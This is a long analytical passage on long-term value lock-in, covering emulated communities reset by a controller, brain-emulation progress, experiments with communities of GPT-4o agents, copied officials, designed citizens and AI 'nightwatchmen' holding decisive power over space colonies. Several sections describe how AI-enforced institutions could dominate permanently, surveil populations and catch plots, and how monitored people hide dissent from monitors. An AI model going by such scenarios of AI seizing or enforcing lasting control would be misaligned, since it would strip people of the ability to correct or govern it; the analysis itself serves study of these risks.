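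Checking more often could avoid most of the waste if departures were sudden. A 20% chance of lasting a century is equivalent to a 98.4% chance of lasting each year. A controller that checked and saved every year would discard only about 1.6 years per century, or 16,000 person-years. But beliefs often change gradually. If faith has been declining for 60 years when it finally crosses the limit, last year's backup contains a community that is about to cross it again. The controller would have to restore a backup from before the decline began, and it might not know when that was.

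The controller would also have to change something between runs, because a computer that starts from the same saved state and receives the same inputs, including the same random numbers, will go through the same steps. An identical rerun would reach the same schism on the same day. New random numbers might be enough if the schism had depended on luck, such as whom a young preacher happened to meet. But if most people find some argument convincing once they hear it, nearly every rerun would end the same way, and the true chance of an acceptable century would be far below 20%. The controller would then have to remove the argument or the preacher, which is ordinary censorship informed by earlier runs.

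Resets select which histories continue, but do not by themselves make anyone's values more stable. After ten acceptable centuries, people might be just as likely to change their minds as the founding generation was. They would look steadfast because the controller had deleted the histories in which people did change their minds. Selection could still affect stability indirectly. If strict schools helped a community stay within the controller's limits, they would be more common in the histories that were kept, and might continue to have that effect. But a community that ended one century barely inside the limits would start the next one close to breaching them.

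The community's stability would also depend on the controller's. If the controller had a 0.1% chance each year of breaking down or changing its aims, the resets would have only an even chance of continuing for 700 years. Running the simulation faster could help if all the danger to the controller came from outside. If the simulated people ran a thousand times faster than the outside world, those 700 years would contain 700,000 simulated years, and the controller would keep about a fifth of them.

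### A church that keeps its members and loses its faith

This calculation assumes that the controller can tell whether a century is acceptable. Suppose it counts only church membership. As before, people remain members and believers in 20% of runs. In another 30%, they remain members and still marry in church, but no longer believe. In the remaining half, they leave.

The controller would now accept half of all runs, so it would need only two runs per century instead of five. Its records would show a very stable religion, but belief would have died out in three out of five of the centuries it accepted. Even if the chances were the same every century, belief would survive ten accepted centuries in a row only about once in 10,000 attempts.

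In real life, too, people's membership of a group may not match their beliefs. About seven in ten Danes belong to the country's Lutheran national church, but very few attend a service on an ordinary Sunday. Changes in doctrine can be even harder to detect. A monitor that checked only the creed and the papacy in 1864 and 1965 would have missed the Catholic Church's reversal on religious liberty, and one that checked only which party governed China would have missed Deng's reforms.

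Resets might make this worse. Residents who knew that open unbelief would end their present lives would have a strong reason to hide it. The controller would then keep the histories in which they hid it best.

The controller could look for sacrifices instead, since people are less likely to give things up for a creed they do not hold. But Karnofsky expects that simulated people could live without hunger, disease or pain. Fasting would then be no sacrifice, so a controller that wanted to test faith this way would have to leave people able to feel hunger.

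### What brain emulation can do so far

Such a community would require copying people well enough to preserve their convictions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a copy that gives the same outputs as the original brain, and an emulation as one that also produces them through the same internal causes. This is a narrower use of "simulation" than in most writing about simulated persons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. Founders who wanted a community of real believers would need emulations, because a congregation that lasts for centuries will face many situations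 that nobody's diary covers.

To make an emulation, researchers would record the activity of a living brain. After death they would preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices and trace the connections between neurons. They would then build a computer model that fitted both the recordings and the map of connections, and test it in a virtual or robotic body. So far, researchers have recorded at most about 80% of the neurons in an animal's brain at the same time while telling individual cells apart, in larval zebrafish.

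Researchers have made more progress with mapping brains. In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research, a partner in the project, calls it the largest brain map to date in *A connectomics milestone*. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so people can use the map to connect a model brain to a virtual body.

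Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In the blog post *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one fly that appeared to play a rhythm game acknowledged that it worked on only one track.

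A start-up called Eon Systems had already made a bigger claim in March. It said it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* described the body stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. But the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body.

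In Shiu's model, every neuron has the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, the contact points between neurons, multiplied by a single constant that the researchers found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it accurately predicted which other neurons would respond and which were needed to start feeding. This is impressive for a model with so little biological detail. But a map of synapses does not show how strong each one is or how long signals take to cross it. The connections in this model also do not change with experience, so a person emulated this way could never learn anything that might change their mind, and nobody would need to reset them.

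Mineault also points out that wiring drives behaviour more in flies than in the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger part. People learn their religion, so success with flies is weak evidence that anyone could copy a believer.

Researchers have mapped much less of the mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain, with around 120,000 neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions of the cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But its makers drew on databases of cell types and connections, so it is a model of mouse cortex in general rather than a copy of one mouse's cortex.

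In humans, the largest comparable map also covers about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the brain. It contains some 16,000 cells, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill more than two trillion gigabytes. Supercomputers have run models approaching the human brain in size, but these used simplified neurons and mainly tested computing capacity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. If such a model learned only to predict the data, it would be more like the diary-trained chatbot than an emulation.

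*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, says the main barrier to brain emulation is a lack of good experimental data, not a shortage of computing power. But the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust had estimated up to 17 years and at least $7 billion. Schons now thinks that a human brain will run on a computer "likely in the next few decades".

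This forecast comes from someone who works in the field, and it depends on much more than brain maps. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its first wiring diagram in 1986, yet models of it still reproduce only certain basic behaviours.

Even if the people in Karnofsky's simulated communities were copied accurately at the start, they would have to go on learning the way real people do, and for centuries. The scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate how long a model can learn goes up only to years. If a model got some feature of learning slightly wrong, the error could build up until people abandoned beliefs they would otherwise have kept, and the controller could not easily tell this from a genuine change of mind.

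### Experiments on communities of AI agents

Researchers can already change the values in a community of AI agents and observe the effects. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated economy called CIVA with 25 agents, each run by the language model GPT-4o. Every day, each agent chooses one of three factories to work in. It can also send messages, give resources away or attack other agents. Each agent uses about one unit of resources a day, and the program removes any agent that runs out.

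A factory with *n* workers produces a fraction 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.3(*n* − 6))) of its maximum output, which the workers share equally. With eight workers, the fraction is about 65%. At the start, the three factories could together produce at most 25 units a day, so they could never quite feed everyone, and agents had good reason either to cooperate or to fight.

The experimenters instructed agents to emphasise or disregard one value at a time from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of ten human values. When all the agents disregarded either benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasising either power or stimulation kept the population low. Disregarding tradition led to a short boom and made collapse rarer, but communities that emphasised tradition cooperated more and shared resources more equally.

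The average population shifted abruptly when the share of agents who disregarded benevolence reached about a quarter, and when the share who emphasised power reached about three-quarters. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the gap between the population at which a community tended to settle and the lower level at which it tipped into collapse. The gap was 19 agents in communities given no instructions about values, but only 5.4 in those whose agents disregarded benevolence.

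If simulated people behaved similarly, a controller that watched average levels of belief might get little warning before a community changed dramatically. The results also suggest that fixing people's values would not determine what happens to their community, since some communities survived and others collapsed even when their members had the same values.

CIVA does not test whether a community would keep its values, because the instructions fixed them. Zhang and colleagues caution that instructions only bias an agent's behaviour temporarily. They chose a harsh environment that makes cooperation especially important, and they expect the exact tipping points to differ between models. They used another language model, GPT-5, to classify what the agents did, and acknowledge that it might share the agents' biases.

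All 25 agents are the same model given different text, and the only memories they carry forward are written summaries of recent days. They are not simulated persons, since nobody copied them from a brain and the experiment provides no evidence that they are people of some new kind. In Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons says that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", but he contrasts this with emulation, which would replicate the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour. GPT-4o can write convincingly about losing one's faith because many people have written about it, so its writing is poor evidence of how a copied congregation would change over a century.

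### Would a church recognise the copies?

Even if emulation worked, a church that copied its congregation might not regard the copies as members. Chiriac (2025), in *The Dilemmas of Moral Autonomy in the Transfer of Human Consciousness*, compares a secular view based on Kant with a Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox one. On the secular view, a person's moral autonomy could survive a transfer to a computer, but the religious view holds that such a transfer is conceptually impossible because a person is an essential unity of body and soul.

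Supporters of uploading often begin from a very different idea of what a person is. The roboticist Hans Moravec identified himself with the pattern and process in his head and body, and dismissed the rest as "mere jelly". In *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, the theologian Lorrimar (2019) responds with evidence that the body shapes how people think. For example, people describe affection as warmth, probably because physical contact with someone they love makes them warmer. But she notes that some supporters, including Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, would give uploaded minds virtual bodies. This might let the copies go on thinking in human ways, but it would not satisfy a church that expects God to raise the bodies of the dead.

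Catholic sacraments pose a more immediate problem. Baptism requires water, and the Mass requires bread and wine. In 2002 the Vatican's council for social communications stated that there are no sacraments on the internet, so the Church would probably not accept simulated bread either.

If a congregation believes that a person cannot be transferred to a computer, an accurate copy of the congregation would believe it too. If the copies knew they were simulated, this belief would imply that they were not the people they remembered being, and perhaps that they had no souls. If they accepted this, they could hardly see themselves as continuing their church. If they revised the doctrine to include themselves, a controller set to detect changes of belief would have to reset them, possibly within days. The controller could avoid this by hiding the simulation from them. Their faith might then be very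 stable, but founders who shared it would think that the sacraments were invalid and that the worshippers were not members of the church.

Christians who believe that God gives each new person a soul could regard the copies as new people in need of conversion, in which case the church would have gained a congregation without preserving the old one. A pope could rule that the copies do continue the original congregation, though Catholics would surely argue over whether this was a genuine development of doctrine. Many Buddhists may see the matter differently, since they deny that there is any permanent self to transfer. If founders fixed their church's doctrine before it had considered such copies, whoever programmed the monitor would have to decide which of these answers counted as a departure from the faith.

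## Copying supporters, designing successors and fixing one's own convictions

Founders might prefer people who never change their minds, rather than having a controller reset the community and discard its history when people do. They could copy supporters they trust, design the next generation to want what the founders want, or encourage believers to make their own convictions permanent.

### A government of copies

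In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Much of his argument is economic. An employer could save an emulated worker's state when she was rested and focused, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and erase the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour or so. The employer could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and erase the rest. Most people would try to avoid being erased, so groups whose members accepted it would have a large advantage.

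The same technique could give a ruler loyal officials. Testers could put copies of a candidate through staged situations and inspect the software directly. Once they found a trustworthy state, they could start billions of copies from it to staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one officer for every resident. Each officer would work only briefly before being replaced by a fresh copy of the same state, so that its values had no time to drift. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny.

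People might agree to be erased for several reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection to some later person, and somebody who accepts this may think that erasing a copy made last night is no worse than forgetting a day. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person would die. But the survey asked about a person with one successor, not about someone erased while other copies carry on. Other people might regard erasure as death and accept it anyway, as some soldiers accept death. Shulman also argues that even a selfish person would want her copies to be unselfish. If she cares equally about two future copies, she will do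 best if they care equally about each other.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that shared values usually weaken as groups grow, so they are stronger in a team or firm than in a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values could be expensive. A group that allowed only brief copies of one mind would also learn less. Copies that specialised in different jobs might have no way to merge what they had learned, and a single mind that was best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before it was copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware.

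This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over an economy by being more productive, but it matters less for a ruler who has no rivals and can tolerate inefficient officials. Hanson's point about learning is a bigger problem for such a ruler. A police officer restored from a state saved a century ago would know nothing about the century since. Shulman suggests saving new states after a worker has learned what a task requires, but each new state would contain new experiences, and the ruler would have to test its loyalty again. Over a thousand years, the saved states could drift much as a succession of human officers would.

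*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) forecasts a society of emulations in which copies of the same person form a "clan". Hanson expects them to trust one another more than family members or identical twins do today, and to act together in politics and finance. But the copies have their own interests, so clans try to keep their members from arguing or competing. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, says Hanson expects this society to be more conformist than ours, since most of an emulation's companions would be near-copies of itself or members of long-established clans. He thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics, and does not predict that one clan will rule. He also expects minds to become inflexible with experience, so that after a few centuries of subjective time they can no longer compete with younger ones. An ageless ruler might therefore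 keep his values but gradually lose the ability to govern.

### Would the Stalins obey one another?

MacAskill's example of a Soviet government staffed by copies of Stalin assumes that the copies would cooperate. But identical minds can want incompatible things if their goals refer to themselves. Ten copies of Stalin would share one goal if he wanted the Communist Party to rule, but they would have conflicting goals if he wanted to rule personally. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that AI systems whose goals do not refer to themselves can be copied to produce a population with identical motives. Developers would have to design the systems to have such goals, whereas copies of Stalin would inherit whatever goals he had.

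Stalin's record gives reason to doubt that copies of him would trust one another. According to Nikita Khrushchev's speech of 1956, 98 of the 139 members and candidate members elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934 were arrested and shot. Each copy would remember ordering such killings and would know that the others remembered it too. In *3. Uploading*, a post on LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley argues that uploads would be no better aligned with one another than people are, and would compete in the same ways. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply added that only some shared values would help. Copies who all believed that the individual comes first would gain little from agreeing about it. They would need to put a particular chain of command above their own lives.

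The copies would also have different experiences. One might run the secret police while another guarded a border post in Siberia and resented his lower position. The regime could replace the guard with a fresh copy every month. Replacing members of the Politburo would be harder, because whoever decided when to replace them could use that power to remove rivals.

The regime could keep its character even if the copies fought each other. If copies of Stalin fought a civil war, the winner would probably still be a copy of Stalin. A policy that all of them favoured, such as keeping the Communist Party in power, might survive any number of coups. In that case, copying would preserve the shared values more reliably than it preserved peace, as long as the fighting did not give outsiders or the rest of the population a chance to take over.

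### One person, one vote

Copying could also let one person capture a democracy without using force, even if the country went on holding free elections. If one of 1,000 voters made 999 copies of herself, she and her copies would have 1,000 of the 1,999 votes. Ten rounds of copying would be enough if she and every existing copy each made one new copy per round. Entrenching laws behind a supermajority would give her opponents little extra protection, since she would need 1,997 copies for a two-thirds majority or 2,996 for three-quarters.

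Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Dearnaley proposes changing the voting rule to count only the original biological person, so that all the copies descended from that person share one vote, one set of rights and one unit of moral weight. Copying would then not help anyone win an election. But a thousand copies would have a thousandth of a vote each, even if they had lived apart for two centuries and agreed about nothing. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among emulations, one commenter noted that if a hundred copies split one person's property and guaranteed income, each share might be too little to live on. The rule also doesn't make clear how to count simulated people who never had a biological original. And if everyone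 eventually became software, it would permanently divide political power among the families of copies that existed at the time.

If the government limited copying instead, each person could keep a full vote, but the government would have to know what was running on every computer. Hanson thinks this would require strong global coordination and surveillance that would be hard to manage. Bostrom and Shulman suggest reducing the intrusion with a digital inspector that examines a private computer, reports whether it found a crime, and discards its memory of everything else. Still, a government that could search every mind would have a powerful tool for staying in office.

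The limits would also not settle what to do about illegal copies. Letting them vote would give people a reason to make them, but denying them the vote would take away their say because of somebody else's crime. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be justified to restrict the copies' political power, to remove the incentive to create them. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed that an illegal copy should take over the rights and property of whoever made it. Another objected that someone about to be copied has no reason to care more about the original than the copy, so the threat would deter nobody.

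A third proposal in the same discussion is to make copies wait before they can vote, as children do, so that they have time to become different people. But a copy running a thousand times faster than a biological person would live through 18 years in less than a week. If the law counted years in the outside world instead, a candidate who did not age could wait. Candidates could also design copies not to diverge. The law might require copies to differ from the original by some minimum amount, but a candidate could change the copies' taste in music and leave their politics alone. If the law required the copies to differ in their politics, the government would be choosing how they voted.

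Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. Running an emulation costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so a thousand copies at normal speed would cost about as much as one copy running a thousand times faster, and would have the same voting power. Splitting the same computing power among more copies would therefore gain no votes, but buying more computing power would, so the rich could buy elections. Hanson acknowledges that the system would also need intrusive monitoring.

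Dearnaley's rule looks hardest to cheat, but it becomes less fair as the copies grow apart. A government could let each family of copies add full voters slowly, though this would only delay a patient candidate. If her copies doubled every 25 years while the rest of the electorate stayed the same size, they would have a majority after about 250 years.

### People made to approve

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill considers choosing the preferences of new minds as well as copying existing ones. After AGI, he suggests, a dictatorship's population might sincerely approve of its ruler because somebody had designed it to. He considers this much more likely than what he thinks people usually imagine, a dictatorship like the one in *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly hates the regime. Whether designed approval could count as consent is a separate question. A ruler who knew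 for certain that nobody would ever rebel would not need to watch or control anyone.

This could stop a society from changing even without a dictator. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences. He thinks parents will probably be able to make similar choices for biological children eventually. If moral progress depends on new generations forming their own views, as Planck suggested scientific progress does, each generation could end it by giving its successors the prevailing moral views.

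The claim about surveillance depends on the words "for certain". If a ruler designed 10 million citizens and the design failed independently in one person out of 10,000, there would be 1,000 dissenters, whom a ruler with loyal machine soldiers could probably ignore. But citizens with the same design would have the same weaknesses. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone discovered an argument that turned the whole population against the ruler, there would be an even chance of this happening within 69 years. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them until an attack worked, then use it on every other copy. A more varied population would be harder to turn all at once, but the ruler would have to test many more designs.

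The design would also have to specify what people approve of. In 1378 the cardinals of the Catholic Church elected two popes within six months, and devout Catholics took opposite sides. Catherine of Siena supported the pope in Rome and Vincent Ferrer the one in Avignon, and the Church later declared both of them saints. Both were loyal to the papacy but disagreed about which man was pope. People designed to love their rightful ruler could likewise fight a civil war over a disputed succession. If they were designed to love one particular ruler, they might not know whom to obey after that ruler died or was copied.

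A designer could give people values that normally lead them to support the ruler, such as piety and respect for order, but new arguments might turn those values against a ruler who seemed to betray them. Martin Luther was a devout friar when he attacked the sale of indulgences, and his piety made him more dangerous to the pope. Alternatively, the designer could make people approve of the ruler whatever they learned. That would be safer for the ruler, but such people could not warn him of a disastrous mistake unless they could criticise his decisions without ever doubting him. It is unclear whether anyone could design a mind that precisely.

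Learning might also change well-designed initial values, as further training changed those of some language models, so a cautious ruler would keep checking on people. Design might still greatly reduce the surveillance a regime needed, because the ruler could test each design thoroughly once and then watch a sample of citizens. It would eliminate surveillance only if the designers could foresee everything people might later learn.

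Even perfect transmission from parents to children would not be enough to keep a society's values the same. Suppose that 99% of people hold one set of values and 1% another, and every child inherits their parents' values exactly. If the smaller group has twice as many children per person as the larger one, it will be the majority after seven generations. To prevent such shifts, somebody would have to control how many children each group had, as well as what those children believed.

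### Making one's own faith unshakeable

People might redesign themselves instead of designing their successors. Today they can influence their own convictions only clumsily, for example by choosing their friends or what they read. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that simulated people could eventually edit their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that biological people might later do something similar by altering their brains. He imagines a religious zealot who chooses to be so certain of his faith that no evidence could rationally change his mind. A political extremist might make her support for her party irrevocable to prove her loyalty.

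Probability theory shows how complete certainty differs from strong belief. Suppose that someone assigns probability *p* to their religion being true, then sees evidence that is *r* times more likely if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability should be *p*/(*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.999 and *r* is 1,000, the probability falls to about one half. If *p* is exactly 1, the probability stays at 1 however large *r* is.

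This would protect the belief that a scripture is true but not any particular reading of it. A believer who could not doubt Genesis might respond to geological evidence by deciding that the six days of creation were long ages, much as the rabbis reread "an eye for an eye" without doubting the Torah. To stabilise a doctrine, believers would also have to fix how they interpreted the scripture.

A preference is especially hard to undo if it includes a wish to keep it. Many smokers would take a pill that removed their craving, but someone who has chosen to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would refuse a pill that removed it. Bostrom and Shulman worry about people who make a change without foreseeing its drawbacks and then have no wish to reverse it. As one safeguard, they suggest saving a person's state before the change, letting the changed person live for a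 while, and then having the earlier version approve or veto the result. This could catch a mistake that the changed person could no longer recognise, but it would not help if the earlier version was already a zealot who approved of the result.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family might also pressure people to change themselves, and they fear a spiral in which rival factions demand ever more extreme loyalty. Religious groups might find such changes particularly attractive. If sacrifices help a church because they show commitment in a way that is hard to fake, an edit to a member's convictions that outsiders could verify would show it better than fasting does. Members would lose the ability to leave, but the church would not need to ask them for any other sacrifice to be sure of their commitment.

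However, the same technology could speed up change. People who are bored with their convictions could replace them in an afternoon, and parents and children might have less in common than they do now. Someone could adopt a new religion, dislike it and choose another. It is not obvious that more people would use the technology to keep their convictions than to change them.

The number of people with fixed convictions might still grow, because nobody who has made theirs permanent will reverse the decision. A small yearly chance of lock-in adds up for the same reason. If 5% of the remaining open-minded people fixed their convictions every decade, half of the original population would have done so after about 135 years. They would not all choose the same convictions, so the result might be a society that disagreed permanently, though the balance between factions could still shift as some grew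 faster than others. New open-minded people could also keep arriving, unless somebody controlled who was born or copied.

Self-modification would therefore stabilise a whole society mainly if the people who fixed their convictions also kept power, the case that worries MacAskill. They might lose power because they could not change their minds. For example, a ruler who could never doubt his generals' doctrine could lose a war to someone who had noticed that it no longer worked.

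## Competition, and how a short hold on power could become a long one

A society that removed every internal cause of change could still lose a war, because its rivals would go on inventing weapons and reorganising themselves. Whatever it had refused to change might turn out to be its weakness. According to Karnofsky, criticism of his account of lock-in on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, emphasised this point.

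Hanson argued more broadly, in his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two ways values might stop changing. A power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any departure from them, or the values that spread best might win out through long competition, without any takeover. Founders can choose the values only if there is a takeover. If competition would always have led to the same result, that result would not count as lock-in on the 2023 definition, because it was never uncertain.

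The book argues that AI systems could keep values in power for ever partly because they would not die. Hanson replies that immortality guarantees neither power nor stable values. He can easily imagine immortals competing without any of them winning. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software does not age, but programmers keep changing it and it tends to decay. He thinks a permanent takeover could happen only if a single AI system quickly became more capable than all of humanity combined, and he doubts that this will happen.

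His examples show that an institution needs more than a long life to keep its values. Finnveden and his co-authors would agree, which is why they add error correction, supervision and resets. Firms have never had anything like resets, because they could not restore a founder from a saved copy. His doubt about the takeover is harder to answer, because none of these measures would make the person using them the only power in the world.

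### Selection without conquest

Rivals can change a society's values without attacking it. Hanson's *On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias, starts from the premise that habits which lead to more descendants become more common, whatever anyone thinks of them. People now want a jumble of things that once helped their ancestors reproduce. He expects that after enough further evolution our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will simply and knowingly want more descendants.

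He does not think a government could prevent this just by regulating who reproduces. Selection would then favour people who were good at influencing a democratic world government or pleasing an autocrat, depending on who made the rules. People who preferred to spend their lives on useful work, such as building bridges, would become a smaller share of the population if that left them with fewer descendants than their rivals.

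Even a very small growth advantage could eventually make a group the majority. If the group started as one person in a million and grew 0.1% a year faster than everyone else, this would take about 14,000 years, which is a short time for anyone hoping to preserve a society for a million years.

However, selection can act only on differences that pass from one generation to the next, and only if those with an advantage are free to multiply. An army of identical, error-corrected copies would have few such differences, and a government that controlled copying could decide how many of each kind existed. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources whatever their ultimate goals. An AI serving a church and an AI serving a dictator could both start by building factories. Selection would still affect the citizens, but people selected for pleasing an autocrat would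 not threaten him much. A democracy with fixed rules would be more vulnerable, because people selected for their influence over the government might use it to change those rules.

Hanson sees a way out, which is to slow all such change almost to nothing. That would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he fears that the civilisation would slowly rot while clinging to its old values. In *Will World Government Rot?*, another Overcoming Bias post, he suggests counting rot among the risks of global governance. He does not claim that stability is impossible, but he doubts that anyone will gain enough control to achieve it and thinks the drawbacks would be too great. Nobody knows how fast a world without rivals would decay, because there has never been one.

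### How the rivalry might end

Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition might stop. One is that whoever first develops AI that can automate science could become overwhelmingly powerful, because a lead of a few months might amount to several centuries of technology. If research sped up a thousandfold, three months would contain 250 years of progress at the old rate. But a rival that was three months behind would have the same technology three months later. To stay dominant, the leader would have to use the gap to disarm its rivals or slow them down, or keep accelerating so that the gap widened. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that such an explosion of progress would make one country or alliance far more powerful than all others, even if no small group took over within it.

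*AGI and Lock-in* mostly considers what would happen after somebody had won. Machines would do all the essential work, so a dominant institution's enemies would have to attack it while being watched by loyal machines that far outnumbered them. The institution could even survive some mistakes. If a plot needed 20 separate steps and each had a 10% chance of exposing it, only about one plot in eight would go undetected, and the institution could learn from those it caught.

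That calculation would not apply to an attack that needed only one step. Finnveden and his co-authors say they are most uncertain here about cybersecurity, since centralised power might allow a worldwide hack that could not happen in a more divided world. Loyal AI systems might also fail to understand the plans of a more capable system that was not loyal, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

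The paper names three things that could end even a dominant institution: an alien civilisation, a lack of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. Aliens are the most likely to matter, because they might already be as powerful as the institution when it meets them. Hanson expects humanity's descendants to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, while Finnveden and his colleagues cite models in which the first sighting is billions of years away. On either view, aliens would not prevent an institution from lasting a million years, but they could well end it before it reached a trillion.

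All this is an argument that a winner could keep its power. It gives no reason to think that anybody will win.

Karnofsky's second suggestion is that the major powers might see the danger of a single winner and divide up the galaxy in advance, promising never to enter one another's territory. *AGI and Lock-in* considers getting rivals to agree a much larger obstacle to lock-in than economic cost. But it speculates that jointly designed AI enforcers, like those in MacAskill's treaties, could make promises easier to trust.

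Rivalry could also end without a winner or a treaty if holding territory were much easier and cheaper than conquering it, a condition MacAskill calls "defence-dominance". Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways round them. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, no later weapon could take it away.

Star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever held one at the start could keep it indefinitely. The method of sharing them out would therefore matter a great deal. A rule of finders keepers would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. The decision might come soon after an explosion of AI progress, because sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output, according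 to MacAskill.

But defence-dominance protects a society only from outside attack. Its people could still change their religion or overthrow their rulers, so defence-dominance preserves values only if the society has already dealt with its internal causes of change.

### The problem of colonies

Expansion into space could also turn a government's own settlers into rivals. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson imagines a world government that controls population growth and value drift at home. Independent colonies could drop its rules, multiply, and eventually out-compete it. Asking for permission across interstellar distances would be very slow, and a single colony that escaped could undo the government's success everywhere else. He thinks the government may therefore be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable limit, even though this would leave it weak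 if it met aliens who had kept expanding.

*AGI and Lock-in* is more optimistic. If every expedition carried the same stable values, the colonies would not need to stay in touch. They might develop different habits but could still share a procedure for settling disagreements when they met again.

Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* proposes something between a ban and a shared set of values. Each probe would carry a superintelligent AI that held decisive power over the colony and enforced a short universal code. The AI would stop the colonists from seizing other people's territory, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves. The post acknowledges that this would be a lock-in event, and its writers would probably oppose it without strong guarantees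 that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

The guarantees would have to be extraordinarily reliable, because the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each had a colony with an independent 1 in 10 billion chance of ever breaking free, about ten colonies would do so. Identical nightwatchmen would all fail together if they shared a bug, but many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed.

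Karnofsky describes three kinds of future. In the first, governments or coalitions lock in whatever properties of their societies they choose. In the second, competition never ends and predictably fills the galaxy with the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings, who may do little except strive for resources. He thinks Hanson's criticism points to this kind of future. In the third, the world stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because somebody deliberately prevented the other two.

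Karnofsky claims that if events this century decide between these outcomes, the century is exceptionally important, even if the world stays open. He does not estimate how likely each outcome is. The categories may also overlap. Under the nightwatchman proposal, for example, colonies would be free to change almost everything except the machine that protected that freedom.

### Given enough time

The argument that a fixed order will eventually appear relies on a small yearly chance adding up. If the chance stays at 0.1% a year, the probability that such an order has appeared is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99.99% after 10,000. *AGI and Lock-in* calls this a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilise some of its features.

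But the total chance of lock-in stays low if the yearly chance falls fast enough. In the earlier example, the yearly chance began at 0.1% and halved abruptly at the end of each century, which gave a total of 18%. If it declines smoothly at the same rate, the total never passes about 13%. With a slower decline, in which the yearly chance falls to a half of its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, lock-in is certain eventually, but it takes about 100,000 years to become more likely than not.

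People may get better at preventing lock-in, and the years when powerful AI first appears may be much more dangerous than those that follow. But trying to prevent lock-in could also be risky. *What We Owe the Future* favours keeping options open for a long period of reflection, and suggests international rules to stop any country becoming too populous. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition this way might itself fix everyone's values. He thinks values would probably converge much faster under such a regulator than under open competition.

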